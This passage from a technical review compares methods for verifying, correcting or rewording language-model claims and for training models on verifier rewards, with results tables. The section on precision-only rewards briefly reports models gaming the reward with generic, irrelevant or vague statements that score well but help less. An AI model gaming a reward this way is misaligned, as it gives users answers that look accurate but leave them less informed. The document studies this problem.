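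A free-text answer also gives the verifier more claims and more wordings to reject than a multiple-choice answer, whose wording is fixed in advance. In *Checking the Checkers*, simple rule-based programs that compare an answer with a reference answer accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. These programs don't use retrieved evidence, but a strict evidence check can also reject correct answers because of their wording.

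Gains from checking do appear in experiments with fixed answer options. *Self-MedRAG* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's explanation against evidence and tries again if too little of the explanation is supported. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 79.8% on PubMedQA, where the answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", and from 80.0% to 83.3% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. However, the system can try again when an explanation fails the check, so the fixed options may not be the main reason for the gain.

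Letting a verifier decline to choose can reduce correct verdicts more than wrong ones. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge each option of 1,000 medical questions separately, using reasoning notes built from a medical database. When it had to answer "true" or "false", it judged 95.6% of options correctly. When it could also answer "unknown", it judged 92.9% of all options correctly, and 96.0% of those it marked true or false. For every 1,000 options, it gave 27 fewer correct verdicts and about five fewer wrong ones.

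Ranjan and colleagues also used "unknown" verdicts to trigger a lookup. In this version, GPT-5.5 wrote its own reasoning notes. If it marked any option "unknown", it received definitions from a standard medical vocabulary and judged all the options again. The share of correct verdicts rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, a gain of about 168 options. Only 64 of the options first marked "unknown" became correct, so most of the gain came from other options. For the second pass, the researchers prompted the model to compare the options and mark exactly one as true, so a verdict on one option could correct the others. The definitions seem to matter too, because a second pass without them gained only 0.2 percentage points on a sample of 100 questions.

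*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) shows how much accuracy a system can lose by withholding answers, even on multiple-choice questions. One model picks an option and supports it with three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge a claim. The system reports the answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the first model never changed its answer.

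The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The table, calculated from the test results, shows the outcomes per 100 questions if the system withholds every answer the verifier doesn't accept. "Strict Haiku" had to challenge at least one claim before accepting an answer.

| Answering model | Verifier | Correct with nothing withheld | Correct and reported | Correct but withheld | Wrong and withheld |
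|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 65 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Strict Haiku | 80 | 58 | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | 42 | 36 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 94 | 56 | 39 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to six attempts | GPT-5.5-pro | 93 | 73 | 20 | 5 |

Making Haiku stricter raised the share of reported answers that were correct from 84% to 90%, but the system reported fewer correct answers. The loss was greatest for Gemini with Flash-Lite, where the verifier withheld about ten correct answers for every wrong one. Gemini was already right 94% of the time, so there were few errors to find. With GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier and up to six attempts, the system withheld about half as many correct answers.

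Sedoc and colleagues intend a stronger model or a person to handle the questions whose answers are withheld, so they don't regard those answers as lost. Without that second stage, the user gets fewer correct answers. They also found that when a verifier lacks the necessary knowledge, the answers it passes can be less accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, 15% of the Sonnet answers that passed Haiku's check were correct, compared with 22% of the rest.

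So having to choose an option protects accuracy, and a system that may withhold its choice loses much of that protection. How much the format itself matters is less certain, because the studies compared used different models, questions and verifiers. Phasook and colleagues ran VeReaFine on closed and open-ended questions and mention that the closed ones improved little, but they analyse only the open-ended ones. Sedoc and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended answers.

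### Questions with several correct answers

When a question asks for a list, each correct answer that a verifier rejects makes the list less complete. In one benchmark, "Who played midfielder for Argentina?" has 98 correct answers, and a user who sees only 80 of them may not notice that any are missing.

In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss with and without a strict check. A model first reads 200 passages one at a time and lists every possible answer, which finds many correct answers but also many wrong ones. A verifier then splits the question into conditions. For a question about people who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, it checks whether each candidate is a person, worked at Curtis and worked at Juilliard. It looks up one extra passage for each of the two workplace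 conditions and keeps the candidate only if it judges all three conditions true.

The experiments used two question sets, QAMPARI and RoMQA, and two versions of Llama 3.1 to read the passages. The eight-billion-parameter version did all the checking. Precision and completeness are calculated here from listed answers instead of claims.

| Questions | Model that read the passages | Precision, before and after the check | Completeness, before and after the check |
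|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 8 billion parameters | 10% → 31% | 70% → 60% |
| QAMPARI | 70 billion parameters | 28% → 37% | 66% → 59% |
| RoMQA | 8 billion parameters | 7% → 15% | 44% → 32% |
| RoMQA | 70 billion parameters | 13% → 20% | 40% → 32% |

For the smaller model on QAMPARI, where 90% of its draft answers were wrong, the check's gain in precision outweighed the loss in completeness. Listing many answers and then checking them also worked better than having the same model read all the passages together, a more cautious approach that gave 27% precision and only 38% completeness.

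The same verifier checked both models' lists, so these results also test the prediction that better drafts lose more correct content for each error removed. On QAMPARI, retention was similar, at about 87% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But the check removed roughly 50 wrong answers for each correct one lost from the smaller model's lists, and only about ten for each correct one lost from the larger model's. RoMQA shows the same pattern, with ratios of about 38 and 16. These ratios are rough because they come from averages across questions, not counts of answers.

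Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct answers that the verifier had rejected from each of two datasets, QAMPARI and RoMQA. In 83% of the QAMPARI cases and 73% of the RoMQA cases, the verifier's passages didn't contain enough evidence to confirm the answer. The reading model had found these answers from partial evidence or its own memory. The verifier had misjudged adequate evidence in 12% of cases on QAMPARI and 26% on RoMQA.

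The precision figures are probably too low. In samples of 100 answers that passed the check but were scored as wrong, 62 on QAMPARI and 48 on RoMQA weren't wrong. Some were correct answers missing from the benchmark's list, while others repeated a correct answer under another name or were more specific or more general than the listed one. For example, the benchmark might list "iPhone" as an Apple product but not "iPhone 15". The verifier may also have rejected answers of this kind, which the completeness score wouldn't count as losses.

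## Experiments that correct, re-check or reword doubtful claims

If a system loses correct content because it deletes doubtful claims, rather than because it verifies them, then it should keep more of that content under the same verdicts by searching again, correcting the claims or making them less specific.

### Searching again

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports the most direct test. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, received small tables with five candidates and had to name the only one that met certain conditions, or answer "not established" if no single candidate qualified. One value that could change the answer was missing, but the model could look it up with a single call. The instructions explained that a missing value meant "unknown", not "false".

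Each table had two hidden versions, and the missing value left a single qualifying candidate in only one of them. The model saw the same text for both, so if it named a candidate without looking up the value, it could be right only by luck.

The model looked up the value in 41 of 64 cases and answered "not established" without looking it up in two. In the other 21, it named a candidate without support; ten of these answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A program caught all 21 by trying each possible value in the gap and checking whether the right answer changed, so it didn't need to know the hidden value. It then fetched the value and had the model answer again.

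Bronder measured the first and last rows of this table, and the other two follow from the counts:

| What happens to the 21 unsupported answers | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps them | 54 | 10 | 0 |
| The system withholds them | 43 | 0 | 21 |
| The system changes them all to "not established" | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| The system fetches the missing value | 64 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the flagged answers removes all ten errors but also 11 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 84% to 67%. Fetching the evidence removes the same errors and keeps every correct answer, but requires 21 extra lookups and 21 extra responses. The verdicts are the same in every row, so the loss in this test comes entirely from what the system does after the check.

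A larger experiment tested whether the new evidence or just the second attempt made the difference. Bronder collected 33 unsupported answers from 512 responses and replayed each one three times, with lookup results that differed by one character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the result ruled them out and kept all 33 when the result supported them. It also kept all 33 when the lookup returned no information, although they still had no support. Similarly, Ranjan and colleagues' second pass over medical questions gained almost nothing without new definitions.

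In Bronder's test, the missing value was always available and the program had its exact location, whereas ordinary searches often fail. If the lookup had worked for only 70% of the 21 answers, it would have settled about 15 of them, giving about 58 correct answers with support. The system would still have to keep or withhold the other six, about half of which would be right. Searching again therefore leaves fewer claims that depend on the choice between a strict and a lenient rule, but does not eliminate them.

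The test also covered only one kind of correction, changing a named candidate to "not established". Another model, Gemma 4 31B, looked up the value in all 512 of its responses, so it had no unsupported answers to repair. In 32 further cases, the table already contained everything needed, and every answer was still correct after the procedure. Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of these, so they don't show how often the program would trigger unnecessary searches in normal use.

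### Early methods for correcting answers

Correction can fix an error without removing the rest of the sentence, but it can also damage text that was already right. Early systems tried to prevent this damage in different ways.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write questions about every part of an answer, then searched Google for each one. The model compared the best excerpt with the answer and edited the answer only if the two disagreed. In one example, the answer had airflow switching between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The excerpt gave about two hours, so the model changed the time and left the rest alone.

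To protect the original text, RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the text survived:

preservation = 0 if the edit changes the intended meaning, otherwise 1 − (characters changed / original length)

If an edit changes 20 characters of a 200-character answer and keeps its intent, it scores 0.9. The score can't fall below zero. Without such a measure, a system could get a perfect score for support by replacing the answer with any document it had found. However, counting characters measures changes in wording rather than in facts, so changing one digit of a correct date would barely lower the score.

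Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, later tested RARR with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the model wrote biographies from retrieved documents, RARR lowered the share of supported claims from 93.4% to 85.5%. When it wrote them from memory, the share barely changed. Li and Flanigan also compared outputs by hand and found that RARR "consistently misses information". They were comparing it with their own method and didn't count the missing facts, so this is weak evidence about how much RARR loses.

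Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write questions to check its own draft, answer them without any documents, and then revise the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered "Chicago", so the revised list omitted her.

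In the better versions of this method, the model answers the questions without seeing its draft, so it can't copy its earlier mistakes. But a wrong answer to a checking question can still lead the model to remove a correct fact. The model may also confirm its own mistakes when it has no outside data (*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

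With Llama 65B, an early open model, the effect on completeness depended on the type of question:

| Questions | Measure | Ordinary answer | After self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 requests for lists of people | Correct names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 56 requests for lists of people | Wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| 418 factual questions with several short answers | Precision | 40% | 50% |
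| 418 factual questions with several short answers | Completeness | 38% | 46% |

The lists lost about a third of their correct names and three quarters of their wrong ones. On the factual questions, both precision and completeness rose. One likely reason is that a question like "Who invented the printing press, and in what year?" has a definite answer, so the model can replace a wrong answer with the right one. When it finds a wrong name in an open-ended list, it can fix the list by dropping the name.

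### Correcting only contradicted claims

Li and Flanigan's Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC) works on individual claims. If the model wrote its answer from retrieved documents, RAC uses the same documents to label each claim "true", "false" or "not mentioned". It corrects the false claims, keeps the others and rewrites the answer. Li and Flanigan also tried deleting the "not mentioned" claims, but this gave worse results in preliminary tests, for which they report no figures.

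If the model wrote its answer from memory, RAC skips the labels and passes every claim to the correction step. Tests on biographies by Llama 2 7B, a small open model that also did its own checking and correcting, show why the two cases need different treatment. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| How the model wrote the draft | Draft | Correct every claim | Correct only claims labelled false |
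|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 48.7% | 79.8% | 50.4% |
| From retrieved documents | 90.2% | 81.4% | 90.7% |

Correcting every claim greatly improved the inaccurate draft but made the accurate one worse, because the model introduced new errors. Checking the claims first protected the accurate draft but prevented most of the useful corrections to the inaccurate one. The damage also depended on which model made the corrections. When GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected every claim in Llama 2's draft, the score stayed at 90.2%.

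RAC's gains were small when drafts were already good. With GPT-4o and retrieved documents, the share of supported claims rose from 92.7% to 92.9%, well within the margin of error. On 100 questions from LongFact, a benchmark of requests for long factual answers, it rose from 82.9% to 83.0%.

These scores measure precision, not whether RAC keeps correct content. In one of Li and Flanigan's examples, a biography of the actress Sara Paxton contained a wrong birth date and named six films. RAC removed the date instead of correcting it. It also lost three of the films because the step that split the answer into claims had left them out. The verifier never rejected those films, so a count of its false rejections would not include them.

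Correcting every claim in a poorer biography of Paxton caused a different problem. The draft listed an older brother, Sean, and the corrected version included a statement that she had no brother by that name. This may be accurate, but it makes little sense to a reader who never saw the draft.

Correction also needs evidence about the particular claim. A system can correct Marten's year of death from the dictionary entry, but it can only keep the Odense claim, delete it or make it less specific.

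### Making a claim less specific

Selective abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues developed, replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. It has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, each of which should follow from the one before. It then rates its confidence in each version.
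4. The system selects the most specific version with a rating above the threshold. If there isn't one, it deletes the claim.
5. The model combines the selected claims into a new answer.

Two claims about Marten, with invented ratings, show how this works:

| Original claim | Less specific versions | Result with a threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| She died in 1960 (60) | She died in the 1960s (70); she died in the 20th century (97) | She died in the 20th century |
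| She taught school in Odense for two years (30) | She taught school in Odense (45); she taught school in Denmark (75); she once worked as a teacher (88) | She once worked as a teacher |

With rewording, the answer contains two true statements about her death and her teaching, although neither is very informative. Deletion would leave out both subjects. The table also shows that a vaguer claim can still be wrong. Marten died in 1958, so "the 1960s" is wrong, as is "1960".

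Goren and colleagues checked 582 of the rewording steps by hand and judged 96% valid, meaning the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

### Measuring the information that remains

Counting claims would treat "born in London" and "born in England" as equally informative. Goren and colleagues instead measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information in a claim = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that kind)

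The counts come from Wikidata, a public database that listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The formula gives about 0.39 for "born in London" and 0.28 for "born in England". Changing London to England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. "She is a person" scores 0 because it fits everyone in the database, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

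The share of information kept is the total score of the reworded answer divided by the total score of the original. Unlike retention, this measure counts false claims as information, so a system that deleted only false claims would have 100% retention but would still lose some information.

Wikidata is also incomplete. For 500 claims, Goren and colleagues compared scores based on Wikidata with scores based on an AI model's web research. The two scores differed by less than 0.05 for about half the claims, and their correlation was 0.75. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging a single claim.

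### Rewording compared with deletion

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and smaller open models, on 183 biographies from FActScore and 76 LongFact questions. At each threshold, they recorded the share of information kept and the share of claims that Wikipedia didn't support. A smaller area under the resulting curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

Rewording doubtful claims reduced this area by an average of 20.7% on FActScore and 13.2% on LongFact, compared with deleting them. It did better for every model on both benchmarks, by 10% to 36%. The claims counted as errors include those for which a Wikipedia search found no support, so some of them may be true.

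Most of this gain seems to come from allowing less specific claims, rather than from the full series of versions. Compared with a simpler variant, in which the model made each doubtful claim less specific in a single step, the full method reduced the area by a further 7% on FActScore and 8% on LongFact. For the same amount of information, Chain-of-Verification's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than the full method's on FActScore and 21 points higher on LongFact.

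The confidence ratings come from the model itself, not from retrieved evidence, so the method can't fix mistakes that the model is sure about. gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims had no support. A threshold of 75 reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information, but the new biography still gave the year of Cukor's death as 1993 instead of 1983. A threshold of 98 reduced the unsupported share to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and one of the remaining statements was the vague claim that "Cukor was an older adult" at the end of his life.

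The method can use other confidence scores. With gpt-oss-120b, Goren and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with a score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The method's gain over deletion on FActScore stayed at about 26%, although both methods did worse overall. They didn't test scores based on retrieved documents.

A verifier that requires support from documents could accept a less specific claim when the documents contain related information. The entry that gives Marten's death as 1958 also supports the claim that she died in the 20th century. But if no document mentions her teaching, the verifier can't confirm that she taught in Odense, in Denmark or anywhere else. The system would then need the model's own confidence, or some other score, to decide which version to use.

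### Do people prefer less specific answers?

Goren and colleagues also tested whether the reworded answers were more useful overall. They used AI judges in place of users. GPT-5.6 compared 100 pairs of original and reworded answers without knowing which was which, judging each pair three times from the point of view of the person asking. The table gives the majority verdicts:

| Model that wrote the answers | Reworded answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
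|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All five | 58 | 21 | 21 |

One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the AI majority on 25. This gives some support for using AI judges, but it is weak evidence of what real users would choose.

The judges usually preferred GPT-5.2's original answers, even though GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage improvement on FActScore. Its drafts had far fewer errors than the other models' drafts, so even a large percentage improvement removed few errors. In many of these pairs, the judges found the two answers about equally correct but the original more detailed. As with deletion, rewording a better draft can correct fewer errors and risks losing more detail.

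### Less specific answers to short questions

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme applied a similar idea to questions with one short answer. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, the system added similar ones until the set covered a chosen share of the 100. GPT-4o then wrote a statement that fit every answer in the set but not the others.

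For example, when asked for the largest city in the United States, the model might answer New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. A group containing New York and Los Angeles is reworded as "a coastal city", which excludes Chicago. If none of the sampled answers is right, the statement may be wrong too. Labelled examples determine how large the group must be to reach a chosen accuracy, with a conformal guarantee.

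GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The small model scored higher on factuality than GPT-4o by answering less specifically. Jiang and colleagues describe the small model as a 7B model, although their experiments used the 8B version of Llama 3.

The small model's higher score doesn't mean it knew more than GPT-4o, because the graders accepted any relevant answer that was consistent with the correct one, even if it was less specific. GPT-4o would probably also score higher if it could give vaguer answers. GPT-4o also wrote the less specific statements for the small model, so the small model didn't produce the winning answers alone.

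The comparison with abstention is fairer because both methods used the same 100 answers to measure confidence. Making answers less specific steadily raised factuality without leaving any question unanswered. On SimpleQA, it did much better than declining the questions the model was least sure about. However, the answers became steadily less informative as factuality rose.

One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The small model's original answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The answer became correct only when it covered all of Ukraine. That would be useful to someone who wanted to know the country but too vague for someone who wanted to know the city.

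### Extra computation, vague answers and exact details

All of these methods need more computation than deleting a claim that has already failed. In Li and Flanigan's tests on biographies, RAC took 3.9 times as long as writing the answer once, and RARR took 70 times as long. Selective abstraction raised the time per biography from 109 to 281 seconds with gpt-oss-120b, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, even though it processed the claims in parallel. These times come from only ten biographies. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer took 231 seconds but reduced the error rate by less than two percentage points, whereas selective abstraction reduced it by about 17 points at a threshold of 80 and kept 76% of the information.

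Jiang and colleagues' method needs 100 answers to every question, plus several further calls to a language model. To avoid this, they trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples to rewrite a claim at a requested level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain". On claims from biographies, the trained rewriter followed the requested level more reliably than the untrained model. The rewriter needs only one step, but the system must still determine which level to request.

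Some statements also become too vague to be useful. Goren and colleagues applied selective abstraction to advice about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. At a threshold of 90, the answer included "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state", which is almost certainly true but uninformative.

The break-even rule can also show when a vaguer claim is worth stating. In the next table, the exact claim has an 80% chance of being true, as before, and a vaguer version is assumed to have a 98% chance. For both versions, the penalties for a false claim are those from the film and medical examples, 1 and 19 times the value of a true exact claim.

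| Choice | Average value, casual use | Average value, high-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| State the exact claim | 0.60 | −3.00 |
| State a vaguer claim worth 70% as much | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| State a vaguer claim worth nothing to the reader | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| Delete the claim | 0 | 0 |

If the vaguer claim keeps 70% of the value, it is the best choice in both cases. But it may be worth nothing if the reader needs the exact detail. An example is answering a question about a child's dose of a medicine by saying that the dose depends on body weight. In high-stakes use, the system should then look for more evidence and, if it finds none, say that it doesn't know the dose.

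## Experiments that train a model on a verifier's verdicts

Deletion, correction and rewording change an answer the model has already written. A developer can also use a verifier's verdicts to train the model to make fewer false claims. After training, the model can answer without a verifier or retrieved documents.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common version compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Developers usually add a drift penalty,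 which grows as the model's choice of words moves away from the original model's.

A model rewarded only for factual precision can raise its score without becoming more useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer consisting of one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer consisting of 50, and is much easier to produce. If the reward also counts the number of correct facts, a model could still score very well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

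Something similar happened in one of their early experiments. When they asked the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler, contradiction-only reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The verifier judges the whole answer instead of each claim, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any.

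In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on real requests to chatbots. They saved up to ten web pages for each request in advance and dropped any request for which they found fewer than three. During training, the model wrote eight answers per request, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the eight most relevant passages.

For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward based on VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and measures the share that the evidence supports. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a system's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers. The score is how often it picks the system's answer, adjusted for length.

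| Measure | Original model | All-or-nothing reward | Share of supported claims as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Wrong answers on PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2% | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA (hard multiple-choice science) | 50.0% | 28.3% | 41.1% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors more than the VeriScore reward did, and it barely changed the AlpacaEval score, which the VeriScore reward cut by almost a quarter. The model trained on VeriScore tended to write general statements that were hard to get wrong. Its training stopped after 1,000 steps, about half the usual number, because its general abilities were getting worse. Longer training might have removed more errors, but it would probably have weakened those abilities further.

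In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 and the average number of correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography. To match this, a filter would have to remove 76% of the unsupported claims and only about 2% of the correct ones.

These counts imply that the unsupported share fell from 71% to 37%, which doesn't match the reported fall from 76.2% to 45.8%. The gap could come from averaging each biography's percentage instead of pooling all the claims, but the paper doesn't explain it. The counts also don't show whether the 8.6 correct claims were among the original 8.8. "Correct" here means that the retrieved evidence supported the claim, so some of the claims that disappeared may have been true.

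The drafts were also very inaccurate, and the theory predicts that checking such drafts costs little correct content for each error removed.

### The cost in short answers

On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues don't list the share of all PopQA questions answered correctly, but their other figures imply it. Before training, 22.3% of the answers that the model attempted were correct, so the 71.2% of questions with wrong answers made up the other 77.7% of attempts:

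questions attempted before training = 71.2% / 0.777 = 91.6%

correct before training = 91.6% × 0.223 = 20.4%

After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions and got 26.8% wrong:

correct after training = 100% − 55.2% − 26.8% = 18.0%

The same calculation works for GPQA:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
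| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Training removed about 18 wrong answers for each correct one lost on PopQA, but fewer than five on GPQA. The original model was much more accurate on GPQA, so this fits the prediction that better drafts lose more correct content for each error removed. The benchmarks also differ in format and subject, which may explain part of the gap.

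By the break-even rule, the training is worthwhile on PopQA if the harm from a wrong answer is at least 1/18 of the benefit from a right one, and on GPQA if it is at least about 1/5.

After training, the model could still give the answers it withheld. When prompted for its best guess, it was slightly more accurate than before training (20.6% versus 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% versus 48.2% on GPQA), so a user who prefers a guess can still ask for one.

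### Why the answers didn't become empty

The all-or-nothing reward doesn't itself encourage complete answers. Under the verifier's instructions, omissions are not errors, so "I don't know" earns the full reward, which is the most an attempted answer can earn. Like any target that allows no errors, the reward also favours short answers.

The answers stay useful mainly because of the drift penalty. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. They don't name the model in this test, but their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without collapsing, so the right weight probably depends on the model.

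They also tested other versions of the reward:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 if nothing in the whole answer contradicts the documents, otherwise 0 | Fewer errors, with general quality preserved |
| Share of claims that the documents don't contradict | The model added correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell |
| 1 if the share of supported claims passes 50%, otherwise 0 | The reward still depended on writing style, and general quality fell |
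| Rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10 | The model learned the styles that the verifier rated highly |

The second version also uses a contradiction-only rule, so leniency alone doesn't explain the main result. Suppose the documents contradict two of an answer's ten claims. Under the second version, the answer earns 0.8, and adding ten irrelevant statements that the documents don't contradict raises that to 0.9. Under the all-or-nothing version, the answer earns 0, even with the added statements, until the model removes or corrects both errors.

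The lenient rule is probably still necessary. If the evidence confirmed 90% of correct claims, independently of each other, an entirely correct biography with 30 claims would pass an all-or-nothing check that required support for each claim only 4% of the time. Almost every answer would then score 0, and the model would learn little except that short answers do better. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't test this combination, although doing so would have isolated the effect of the verdict rule.

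Other researchers have had less success with the method. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models of up to 14 billion parameters with the all-or-nothing reward and with a version of the VeriScore reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, the supported share of Qwen3-8B's claims in biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Across five benchmarks, the share rose only from 60.2% to 62.7%. Differences in training or scoring may explain why the two papers' results differ, but so far only one team has reported a large improvement on biographies.

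### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept precision as the main reward and tried to close the loopholes with two more terms. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, the reward is:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much they count. VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

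Llama 3.1 8B was trained first on examples and then with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
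| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the precision-only reward didn't make answers less detailed. This may be partly because the formula divides by T + 1, which avoids division by zero but also penalises very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct earns 0.5, while one with 19 correct claims out of 20 earns about 0.9.

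The precision-only model still scored well without being more helpful. Its answers contained more correct facts than the original model's, but the judge liked them less because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. The resulting model scored far better than the original on precision and number of supported claims, yet it lost almost two thirds of the comparisons. Counting correct claims is therefore not enough to show that an answer has stayed complete, because the claims must also be ones needed to answer the question.

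The relevance term fixed most of the problem. The paper presents a reward with three parts, but its main model was trained with the weight on detail set to zero. Training and the final test used different models as judges, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to satisfy one judge, but no people rated the answers.

Training can also reward completeness directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that compares each answer with a checklist of facts prepared in advance, measuring both precision and how much of the checklist the answer covers. It needs no searches during training. When answers were checked one after another, this method took 57 seconds, compared with 235 for VeriScore. It also required a one-off preparation of about 20 hours.

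A reward can also give unconfirmed claims neither credit nor a penalty. In *FARCA* (2026), a claim earns up to 1 if the evidence supports it, as little as −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the verdict is neutral.

### The reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A language model judged correctness by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so gaps in the retrieved evidence didn't affect the verdicts.

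If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, attempting it earns 2q − 1 on average. With a reward of a for declining, the model should answer when:

q ≥ (1 + a) / 2

The break-even rule applies here too, and the reward for declining sets the threshold. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of correct answers are calculated from the reported scores.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
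|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones. Of the additional answers withheld in that last step, about 63% would have been correct. That is what one would expect if the model were now declining questions on which it was between 50% and 75% confident. (These are net differences between separately trained models, so the match could be partly luck.)

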